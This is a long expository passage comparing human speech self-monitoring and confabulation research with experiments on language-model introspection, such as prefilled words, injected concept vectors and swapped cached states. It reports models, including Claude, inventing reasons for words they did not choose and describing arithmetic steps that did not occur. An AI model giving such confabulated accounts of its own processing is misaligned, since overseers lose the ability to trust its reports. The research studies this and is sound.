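*Perceptual uniqueness point effects in monitoring internal speech* (Özdemir, Roelofs and Levelt, 2007) provides more direct evidence that people listen to their inner speech. A word's uniqueness point is where a listener has heard enough to rule out every other word. It should affect how people recognise a word but not how they produce one. In the experiments, it affected responses when people silently checked the names of pictures for a particular sound, but not when they named the pictures. Gauvin and Hartsuiker reply that the effect could reflect how predictable each successive sound is. They add that eye-tracking experiments found no sign of people listening to inner speech while they were also speaking aloud.

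Even if people listen to their inner speech, they may not compare its meaning with the message. Slevc and Ferreira (2006), in *Halting in single word production*, reasoned that a check is most likely to miss an error that resembles the right word in whatever the check compares. They had students name drawings as fast as possible. On a quarter of the trials, the students heard a different word and had to try to stop. For a drawing of a lamp, the word might be "candle" (similar in meaning), "landing" (similar in sound), "lantern" (both) or "package" (neither). If speakers compare meanings, stopping should be harder after "candle" than after "package".

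In five experiments, some with written words, speakers found it harder to stop when the experimenters' word sounded like their own, but not when it was similar in meaning. Slevc and Ferreira conclude that speakers compare words at the level of sound. This keeps Levelt's loop but moves the comparison away from the message. However, the task only approximates self-monitoring, because the word speakers checked came from the experimenters and not from their own inner speech.

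A check on sound alone would also not easily explain the repairs in Levelt's corpus, more than a third of which replaced a wrong word. If a speaker mistakenly chooses the lemma for "right", the planned sounds are those of "rechts", and the inner speech matches them, so the check would find no error. Either speakers sometimes compare meanings, or the sounds of the correct word remain active enough to cause a conflict.

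If people monitor their own speech through comprehension, brain damage that impairs one ability should also impair the other. But some patients understand speech well and still fail to notice their own errors, and a few of these can catch errors in other people's speech. Hartsuiker and Kolk answer that such patients may have lost some other part of monitoring, such as the ability to compare what they said with what they meant to say.

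The opposite case is harder to explain. One woman's ears worked normally, but she had lost almost all ability to understand speech or other sounds. She still corrected, or tried to correct, many errors in the sounds of her own words, but ignored errors of meaning. Defenders of the loop can say that monitoring doesn't need the stages of comprehension she had lost. A simpler reading is that she checked sounds within production but could no longer check meanings, because checking meanings requires comprehension. That would favour a hybrid.

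Other patients are less informative. One patient with Broca's aphasia, a disorder that makes speech halting, detected 84 per cent of sound errors in other people's speech, about as many as healthy listeners did. The patient succeeded in only 38 per cent of repairs to such errors in their own speech, but often tried several times, so the difficulty may have been in producing the right sounds rather than noticing the wrong ones.

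Gauvin and Hartsuiker conclude that the patients rule out Levelt's theory. That seems too strong, because the theory has many ways to accommodate them, but it now looks unlikely that speakers check their speech only through comprehension. The rapid stops and the woman who couldn't understand speech are easier to explain if production has some check of its own, as is adding "of the paper" if people also listen to themselves.

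### Hearing oneself say another word

All of these theories assume that the speaker has something definite to say. Lind, Hall and colleagues (*Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, 2014) share Dennett's doubts about this assumption and propose that speakers listen to themselves partly to find out what they mean. They tested this by having people say one word and hear themselves say another.

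In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) gave 78 Swedish speakers a Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. The speakers heard their own voices through sound-insulating headphones, and the experimenter secretly recorded them saying "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green) during the task. Later, when a speaker correctly said "grey" on seeing the word "green" in grey ink, the software blocked the spoken "grey" from the headphones and played the speaker's recorded "green" at the same moment. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

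This happened four times in 250 trials. The question also appeared after four unaltered trials, where the speakers repeated what they had said 99.4 per cent of the time. Afterwards, an interviewer asked them increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd, and finally revealed the trick. Even a vague suspicion at that stage counted as a detection.

Once speakers had noticed an exchange, they could watch for others, so Lind and colleagues discarded the 129 trials that followed a first detection. This left 155. In 92 of these, the inserted word started within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken one, and speakers detected 32 per cent of the exchanges. Only 4 per cent were certain detections. When the timing was worse, the rate rose to about 56 per cent. The speakers missed 91 exchanges altogether, and this is how they responded to them:

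| Response after saying one word and hearing another | Trials |
|---|---|
| Reported saying the inserted word | 35 |
| Corrected themselves, for example "I mean grey" | 15 |
| Reported the word they had really said, but told the interviewer they had been correcting a mistake | 27 |
| Unclear | 14 |

In the first three rows, the speakers believed that they had said the inserted word. These rows cover 77 trials, which is 85 per cent of the missed exchanges and half of the 155 trials.

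Critics objected that speakers had detected about 73 per cent of the exchanges. They seem to have reached this figure by counting the 129 discarded trials and the 14 unclear ones as detections, which gives 207 of 284. Lind and colleagues have the stronger argument, because someone who knows about the trick no longer checks their speech in the ordinary way. The best measure is each speaker's first exchange, before anyone had been alerted to the trick. Speakers detected 38 per cent of these, so most people missed the first exchange.

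The critics also said that a recording in headphones doesn't sound like one's own voice, which speakers hear partly through the bones of the skull. People sometimes confuse what they are saying with other speech around them, so a stranger's voice might have had the same effect, which Lind and colleagues did not test. They answered that their theory doesn't require a perfect imitation, since speakers accept any plausible evidence of what they said. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't settle whether the speakers were using feedback from their own voice or were merely distracted by a voice.

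Another objection was that naming the color of the ink while ignoring a printed word is demanding and leaves less attention for monitoring. Lind and colleagues think the task made monitoring unusually easy, because there was one right answer, the speakers had just seen it, and they hardly ever made mistakes. Both points may be true. The inserted word was always the printed one, which the speaker had just been trying not to say, so both words were probably active in the speaker's mind and it was reasonable to conclude that they had slipped.

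The choice of words may also have mattered. "Grå" and "grön" begin with the same two consonants, and similarity of sound made stopping harder for Slevc and Ferreira's students. Lind and colleagues themselves predict that someone who names a picture of a cat and hears "mat" would reject the word, because it makes no sense in the situation.

### How people know what they meant to say

The missed exchanges are less of a problem for Levelt than they seem. Speakers in his own data left more than half of their wrong colour names uncorrected, even though nobody was altering what they heard. When a speaker says "grey", hears "green" and adds "I mean grey", they are doing what his theory predicts of someone who compares the heard word with the message and finds a mismatch. The speaker mistakenly believes they said "green" but correctly reports what they meant. The same is true of the 27 trials in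 which speakers gave the right answer and believed they were correcting themselves.

The theory doesn't easily explain why inner speech wasn't enough for speakers to know which word they had said. If they had already parsed "grey" internally, they had evidence that they had planned the right word, and their mouths had just made the movements for it. Lind and colleagues conclude that either people can't monitor inner speech while talking aloud, or what they hear can override it. People therefore seem to rely heavily on what they hear to determine which word they said.

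The experiment is weaker evidence about what the speakers meant to say, because the question on the screen was only about what they had said. Those who answered "green" may have known that they had meant to say "grey". The corrections don't prove that the speakers remembered an intention either, since they could have worked out the right answer from their memory of the ink.

A speaker's account of what they meant is stronger evidence of an intention when it contradicts their words. If a speaker says "right, sorry, left", the correction to "left" can't have come from hearing "right". It came from the message or from another look at the pattern, both of which are sources other than the words. If the speaker says "left" and later insists that they meant "left", they may be remembering the message or inferring it from the word, as a listener would. Most of what people say goes uncorrected, so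 most claims of the form "I meant to say that" agree with the words and are weaker evidence.

Lind and colleagues expect people to accept exchanged words in spontaneous speech too, because there is rarely only one right thing to say. Someone who called their brother "careful" but heard themselves say "cautious" might accept the word and continue from there. The experiment couldn't test this, since they had to know in advance which word each speaker would say.

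## How language models check their own output

Lind and colleagues used headphones and a recording to make people believe they had said a word they hadn't. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model more simply, by prefilling part of its response and then asking whether it meant that text. They can also change what the model had computed before the prefilled text appeared, which Lind and colleagues couldn't do with their speakers.

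A model could check a word it has written in two ways. It could reread the conversation and judge whether the word fits, as a listener would. Or it could compare the word with something it had computed earlier, as Levelt's speaker compares a word with the message in working memory. The second way is possible because the key-value cache stores results from earlier positions, which the model can use at later ones. But a model can't catch a word between choosing it and writing it, because the network only processes a sampled word once it is in the text.

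### Asking a model whether it meant a word

Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word they thought about when they read it. Lindsey prefilled the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident. This is correct, but anyone who read the conversation could have guessed it, because "bread" has nothing to do with a painting.

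Lindsey then reran the same conversation, but injected the concept of bread into the activations on the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 now more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In one transcript, the reason was so strange that the model then backed away from it.

The full experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, with injections at many layers and five strengths. Another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. Lindsey compared the results with trials that had no injection and trials that injected another concept. Injecting the matching concept significantly reduced how often Opus 4.1 disowned the word, but only within a range of layers, and most strongly just past the middle of the network. The effect was about as strong in Opus 4 and weaker in many other Claude models.

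When Lindsey injected the concept after the prefilled word, on the tokens of the question about it, the injection had no similar effect. If it had only biased the model toward bread or toward saying yes, it should have worked there too. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal states from before the word. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word in the reply, represented by the query, with what the model had been about to say, represented by the key.

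It is less certain that those earlier states were an intention. Lindsey took each concept's vector from a moment when the model was about to talk about that concept, which suggests that they were. But the injection covered the tokens of the sentence, not the later position where the model chooses its reply. It may have led the model to process the sentence as related to bread, making "bread" a reasonable reply. This could happen without the injection replacing the sentence. In a related test with the same sentences, all the models both named an injected concept and copied the sentence word for word more often than chance.

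### Swapping the cached states of a request

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for a stored intention in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They gave it eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1. They did the same with the version that had only been pretrained. For all eight requests, the post-trained model named fewer different topics and gave its most common topic more often.

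G. and Lindsey conclude that the model settles on a topic before writing its first token. The counts alone don't establish this, because a model could also choose the same favourite food only when it reaches that word. A second experiment gives their conclusion some support. They prefilled the start of an answer about a particular topic, such as "Haggis is", after either the open request or a request to describe haggis. In every domain, the post-trained model was less certain about its next tokens when the prefill followed the open request, as expected if it had been going to write about something else. The pretrained model showed the opposite pattern.

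They then altered the stored states directly. A system prompt told the model there was a 50 per cent chance that someone had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer the request, examine its answer and finally judge whether it had been prefilled. Each open request had a partner with the same number of tokens, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", so the researchers could replace the keys and values of the user's tokens with the partner's and leave the answer's unchanged.

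| Cached states of the user's tokens | Model's own answer to the open request | Answer with a prefilled opening about haggis or another set topic |
|---|---|---|
| From the open request | Verdict: not prefilled | Probability of the verdict "prefilled": 0.56 to 0.99 |
| From the partner request | Verdict changed to "prefilled" in 8 of 8 domains | Probability below 0.01 in four of five domains, 0.16 in the fifth |

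The false verdicts in the middle column depended on when the swap began. The swap worked when it began at the first token of the answer in five domains and at a later point in the other three. For the last column, G. and Lindsey used the five domains in which short prefills reliably led the model to report a prefill. The exception was the request for a chemical element.

The swap worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before the model examined it. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with the cached states only when it has to judge that answer. This is the closest parallel so far to Levelt's perceptual loop, which also compares finished words with an earlier message. Levelt's speakers do this unprompted, however, whereas the model was asked to check and warned that half its words might be someone else's.

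The experiment has a weakness, however. Later positions get information about the request only through the keys and values of the user's tokens, so after the swap the model is in effect processing a conversation in which someone asked about haggis and got an answer about, say, pizza. A careful reader with no memory of any intention would also find that answer suspicious, and would find an answer that begins "Haggis is" natural after a request to describe haggis. A cleaner test would leave the request unchanged and alter only the part of the cached states that represents the model's own choice of food. Lindsey's injection of "bread" comes closer to this, because it left the words of the request in place.

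The reasons the model gives for its verdict don't reliably show how it reached that verdict. In one transcript, it correctly reported a prefill and explained that the first sentence was a bit more poetic than its usual tone. The system prompt had told it to look for changes of style. But the swaps reversed verdicts without changing a word of the answer, so style can't have determined them.

### Surprise as a monitor inside production

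The rivals to Levelt's theory put at least some of the checking inside the production system. In the conflict account of Nozari, Dell and Schwartz, the brain notices a likely error because two words are highly active at once, and it doesn't need to know which of them the speaker meant. G. and Lindsey found something similar in how certain a model is about its next token. They measured this with entropy, which is high when many tokens have a fair chance, and they measured how unexpected a token is with its surprise:

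H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

S = −log p(the token that appears)

In the earlier example, a model continues "From the white dot, go" with "left", "right" or "up", with probabilities of 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The entropy is about 0.52. The surprise is 0.17 if the software draws "left" and 2.17 if it draws "right".

To see how surprise affects what follows, G. and Lindsey added different tokens to the same text and measured the entropy of the next prediction, H′. The change was roughly

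(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The fraction on the right compares a token's surprise with H, the average surprise the model should expect. It is about 3.1 for "right" and −0.7 for "left". So "right" tends to make the model less certain about what comes next, and "left" tends to make it more certain. The value of a was similar in chats and on web pages. β was near zero on web pages but strongly negative in chats, where the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

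Surprise seems to be a cause of this change. When the researchers pushed the activations towards states typical of high surprise, the entropy of the output rose. The activations also represent the entropy itself, which is a closer equivalent of conflict between words than surprise is, but pushing the activations along that representation barely changed the output.

Like conflict, surprise depends only on how strong the competing words were, so a model with a definite plan to write "left" and a model with no plan beyond the next token could both register "right" as surprising. But this monitor covers everything the model reads, including text it didn't write, since pretrained models respond to surprise when reading web pages too. It also doesn't stop the model or make it correct anything.

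G. and Lindsey tested whether the verdicts about prefilling depend on this signal. They split the effect of a cache swap into the part within the representations of entropy and surprise and the part outside them. The part within them did not change the verdict, and the part outside them had the swap's full effect. The model's report therefore relies on a comparison separate from the signal that alters its certainty.

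G. and Lindsey think the separation may explain a disagreement in earlier research. Some researchers found that models prefer their own writing simply because they assign it a higher probability, while others found that probability poorly predicts whether a model says it wrote a text.

The J-lens, which lists the words an activation disposes a model to say, shows another reaction, and it does so without anyone asking the model what it intended. When Gurnee and colleagues prefilled a reply that went against the model's preferences, the lens listed "BUT". This looks like the start of an objection that a reader of the text alone would have missed. We can't tell from one word whether the model was comparing the text with something it had been about to say, or would have objected to the same statement anywhere.

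### Reporting an injected thought

Lindsey also tested whether models notice interference that leaves no trace in the text. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The thoughts were vectors for 50 words, such as "dust" and "poetry". A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming it, and named it correctly.

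Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Answering yes is more informative than naming the concept, because a vector for "dust" makes a model more likely to write "dust" whether or not it has noticed anything, while nothing about dust favours the word "yes". To check that injections didn't simply make the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also asked it questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Opus 4.1 was no more likely to answer yes to these with an injection than without one.

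Some failures resemble monitoring through Levelt's outer loop. With "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, the model first denied detecting anything. It then wrote the word mid-sentence, where it made no sense, remarked that this was odd, and reported an injected thought. A listener could have drawn the same conclusion from the stray word, so Lindsey doesn't count such cases as introspection.

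For this task, injections worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Injections there had no effect in the test with the prefilled word, where the best layer was nearer the middle. Models therefore probably don't have a single ability to examine themselves that serves both tasks.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that detecting an injected concept relies on the feed-forward networks of many middle and late layers, where some features, called evidence carriers, feed into others called gates. Naming the concept depends on partly different circuits. Detection was strongest when the model was in its post-trained role as an assistant. It improved by about 50 per cent when they removed the directions in the activations that lead to refusals, and by about 75 per cent when they added a vector trained for the purpose.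 The models evidently had more information about the injection than they normally reported.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, saw this gap directly. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. They removed the vector before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only through the cache. The injection barely changed the output, where the probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. But the logit lens, applied to intermediate layers, showed a signal in a form close to words. The probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent a few layers before the end and then fell sharply in the last two or three.

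Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9 per cent after an injection, but only to 0.8 per cent without one. Two other results make it doubtful that the explanation worked by teaching the model where to look. With a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed especially salient, meaningless filler text of the same length worked better than the explanation. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation cut accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. Prompts clearly affect whether a model reports what it has detected, but researchers can't yet predict how.

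### What models know about the injection

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its usable replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses did not resemble the injected concept, although they should have if the models had partial access to it.

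The timing fits this account. In Qwen, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on which layer received the injection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen still reported the injection almost as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. The model seems to report first that something is wrong, then name a concept because the continuing injection pushes it towards that word.

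One of their experiments also bears on whether models merely reread their own text. They replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with an out-of-place word such as "Bread." The odd word never led either model to report an injected thought when there was none. When a thought had been injected and the word matched it, the models got much better at naming the concept but only slightly better at detecting it. The models therefore seem to detect injected thoughts mostly from their internal states, but to use the text as well when identifying them.

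A monitor that detects only that something is wrong is much like the one in the conflict account, which doesn't supply the right word either. In the test with the prefilled word, however, only a concept that matched the word made Opus 4.1 more willing to claim it as its own, so that check must have used the content of the earlier states.

Even when a model reports an injection, it may not have detected one. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. In one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 per cent of its coherent replies. In that setting, it reported an injection in itself more often than it made any of these other claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think that it does detect some injections.

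Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the remainder is about internal states. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, using sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about" followed by the concept's name. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. That answer was fairly reasonable, because the choices didn't include prompt manipulation. But when Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third choice, no model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama mostly chose injection and Gemma mostly chose nothing.

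This is good evidence that these models respond to anomalies of any kind. It is weaker evidence about Claude, partly because outsiders can't repeat the test on Claude's activations, and partly because the injections were made at different depths. In the best settings they reported for each model, Singh and colleagues injected the concept between the second and eighth layers, while Lindsey's injections worked best much deeper in the network. An injection in such early layers is almost a change to the input, so it should be hard to distinguish from a manipulated prompt.

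Singh and colleagues also found surface cues in a different experiment that seemed to show introspection. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two classes by the model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences, which seemed to require it to read those activations. But simple classifiers that saw only the input vectors did about as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

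They add that reading internal states is not enough for introspection. A model also uses its internal states when it judges whether a film review is positive, and nobody would call that introspection. They want evidence of a separate process whose subject is the model's own computation, and consider the work of Macar and colleagues a first step that still can't rule out ordinary anomaly detection. A useful error monitor may not need to meet this standard, since the conflict monitor proposed for people would also fail it. The standard matters more for explanations, because a model that can tell only that something is odd has no basis for saying what caused it, and a wrong answer such as "apple" sounds just as confident as a correct one.

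### Writing and judging with one network

A transformer writes and judges text with the same layers, but Marklová and colleagues showed with their poems that the role it is given still affects its token probabilities. The effect is largest at the beginning of a poem. In the curves they fitted for Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between writing and rating falls from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth, while the gap between two differently worded requests to write falls from 0.011 to 0.008. As the poem gets longer, its text increasingly determines the model's predictions. In the Gemma and Qwen models, however, the gap between writing and rating didn't close in this way.

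The two sets of probabilities still had a correlation of about 0.97 or 0.98 in Llama. A model rating its own poem therefore assigns nearly the same probabilities to the words as when it wrote them. This could make some errors hard to catch, because a wrong word that had a high probability during writing will probably have one during rating too.

Marklová and colleagues' Llama model had only been pretrained, so a model can respond to the role of writer or judge without training as an assistant. Models seem to learn to recognise their own text later in training. G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models read one another's answers to the same 20 questions, and each model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. They then followed a 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, through its training. After pretraining, its entropy was similar on its own answers and other models' answers. Training on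 example replies lowered its entropy on its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between replies extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text outside any chat. The effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

The difference also appears in the activations. G. and Lindsey kept the model and chat format the same but replaced the assistant's turns with another model's writing. The directions that represented entropy and surprise were then nearly at right angles to the ones the model used for its own writing. The model reads and writes with the same weights, but a probe trained on text it has only read may not work on text it has written.

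## Explanations given after the fact, by people and by models

When Claude Opus 4.1 accepted an injected "bread" as its own word, it also made up a reason for having said it. People make up reasons for their own behaviour too, even when nobody has interfered with their brains. Making up such a reason afterwards and offering it as the cause is called post-hoc rationalisation. Psychologists also call it confabulation when the speaker believes the explanation.

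Suppose a woman turns down a job because the interviewer reminded her of a teacher she disliked, but tells her friends that the commute was too long. She is lying if she knows that the resemblance was her reason and hides it. She is rationalising if she never noticed the resemblance and named the commute because it is a common reason to turn down a job. She has made an honest error if she tried to recall her reasons but confused this job with another. If the commute and the resemblance both mattered, her explanation is true but incomplete.

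When a woman says her commute decided a choice she made, her friends hear the same sentence whether she is reporting the cause or rationalising. A rationalisation can even be true by luck, if the commute did decide the matter but she named it only because it sounded plausible. So finding out what caused someone's behaviour is not enough. Researchers also need evidence of where the explanation came from, which is harder to get.

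### Reasons that an outsider could guess

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects experiments in which people were wrong about why they had done something. Levelt cites the paper in support of his perceptual loop. In one of their own experiments, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

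The stockings were identical, so the choice cannot have depended on a difference in quality. Another experiment is less conclusive. Eighty-one students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the answers Nisbett and Wilson hoped to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent on average. When asked why they had said "Tide", students said that it was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pair, although nearly all of them still remembered it.

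Some of these explanations may have been right. Of every 100 students who had learned a pair, about 20 gave the prompted answer, and about 10 would have given it anyway. The share of these answers due to the word pairs is therefore

(0.20 − 0.10) / 0.20 = 0.5

For the other half, "my mother uses it" could well have been the real reason, and the experiment can't show which students were in which half. When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But the students seem to have been guessing. For some of the eight prompted answers, nobody reported an effect, and for another, more than twice as many students reported an effect as the pair had probably influenced.

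An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier suggests that such guesses draw on how closely a possible cause resembles the result. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people didn't think of this on their own. Maier then walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and people typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had found it, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and only after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of them said that the twirling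 had helped and the swinging cord had not. A weight on a cord looks much more like the solution than a moving cord does.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own behaviour by asking what would plausibly cause it. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may be relying on the general knowledge that people usually enjoy parties for that reason, and have checked only that none of their enemies came. If this is right, outsiders should explain the behaviour the same way as the people themselves.

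Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having people read the file of a woman applying to work as a counsellor. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers made four judgements about her and said how each fact had influenced each judgement. Outside observers, who never saw the file, said how such facts would influence their judgements. The table gives the correlations.

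| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' explanations and observers' guesses | Readers' explanations and the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers explained their judgements of intelligence very accurately, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people know that good grades make someone seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct explanation counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

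This observer test is a good idea, but its first use was weak because each correlation compares averages for just five facts, and averages hide differences between people. If the spilled coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others less, and all of them reported this correctly, the average effect and the average reported effect would both be close to zero. Critics who reanalysed the data found signs that the readers did have some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the people were at reporting it.

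### Defending a choice one never made

Group averages can't show that a particular customer gave a false reason. Lars Hall, who later worked on the experiment with exchanged words in headphones, helped develop a method that can. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair they found more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

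People noticed the trick immediately in 46 of 354 cases, or 13 per cent. Including cases that came out in interviews raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. The trick was no easier to notice when the two faces were very different than when they were similar. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

Some people explained their choice by features that only the wrong photograph had, such as dark hair when they had pointed to a blonde, so their explanations can't have been true. Others praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. They had apparently remembered a real reason for their choice without noticing that it didn't fit the face in front of them.

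Independent raters who did not know which photographs had been exchanged found the explanations for exchanged and unexchanged photographs equally emotional, detailed and confident. Listeners therefore can't use confidence or detail to tell true explanations from false ones. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, that confabulation is normal and true explanations are the exception. That goes too far, since a true memory and a false one can sound equally confident.

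Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the trick but were too polite to mention it. The effect also isn't limited to photographs, which are easy to confuse. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), the same group had people choose between two jams or two teas, then sample their choice again and explain it. The researchers had secretly switched the contents, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half.

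In both experiments, the researchers gave people false evidence of what they had chosen. People don't normally get such evidence in ordinary life, so the experiments can't show how often people's everyday explanations are false.

### Thinking aloud and explaining later

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argue that Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people for information they never had. In their account, people can report what they are attending to and, for a short time afterwards, what they remember of it. They have to infer anything else. A person who multiplies 17 by 24 while thinking aloud will probably say "340" and "68", because those numbers are in their mind. A week later, the same person may just describe how schools teach multiplication.

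There is another difference besides timing. In one of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson cite, people took electric shocks, and the interviewer then told them that they had taken more than average and asked why they supposed that was. People could answer this without remembering anything, and the wording invited a guess. They couldn't remember why they differed from a group of strangers, because they hadn't compared themselves with those strangers.

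Reports made during a task match behavior much better than explanations given afterward. In a 1963 experiment, people stated the rule they were using just before they sorted each card, and they followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Saying the rule aloud may account for part of this agreement, since people may feel bound to do what they have just announced. Ericsson and Simon believe that thinking aloud does not change how people think if they only voice what is already in mind, but that asking them for reasons can change it.

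Their account also predicts that, with practice, people stop attending to the steps of a task and can no longer report them. In one experiment, students used words from earlier lists to memorise new pairs, and most could report this. After ten extra rounds of practice, far fewer reported it.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Levelt makes a similar distinction for speaking. It is still an open question how often people attend to the factors that determine their choices.

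Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people's explanations of some choices are often accurate. Their participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as its size and how much traffic was nearby. Afterwards, the participants said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices.

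For people choosing between homes, the average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 in one version and 0.86 in another. For other participants, who chose between films, it was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when they were excluded. The researchers also asked how people had combined the attributes, such as whether they had weighed the exact sizes of two homes or only noted which was bigger. Between 35 and 47 per cent described the whole method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

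Morris and colleagues then repeated the observer test with stricter rules. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and was paid more for describing more accurately how that person had chosen. The participants had not been paid for accuracy, but their own accounts were still more accurate than the observers', with average correlations of 0.80 against 0.63 for homes and 0.57 against 0.32 for films. The participants might have relied on personal theories, such as "I'm someone who hates small homes". Morris and colleagues think such theories are unlikely to fully explain the participants' accuracy, because experience of choosing homes or films made no difference to it.

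However, the conditions of the experiment were favourable to introspection. Participants saw every attribute in words on the screen and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. By contrast, someone who picks the stockings on the right has not considered their position as a reason to choose them. The two sets of results are compatible if people can report the considerations they weighed but not influences they never considered. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this by influencing choices with subtle visual cues and seeing whether people can report the change.

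### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed that it carried a 1 when it added 36 and 59, an explanation similar to those that Nisbett and Wilson collected. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum to parallel paths in the model's activations, one estimating its size and another working out its last digit.

The method that the model described goes like this:

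6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1
3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95

With the parallel paths, suppose the estimate is 92. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5, so the answer is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. That is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, and it involves no carrying.

The model's account is partly right, since both methods use the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. But it also includes a step that did not happen, carrying, so it is partly false as well as incomplete. It would be a lie only if the model could have reported the parallel paths but described carrying instead. The tracing gives no evidence of this, and models use much information that never reaches the J-space. Most likely, the model learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition from human texts,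 which often describe carrying. The account fails the observer test because an outsider who knew nothing about the model would have given the same one.

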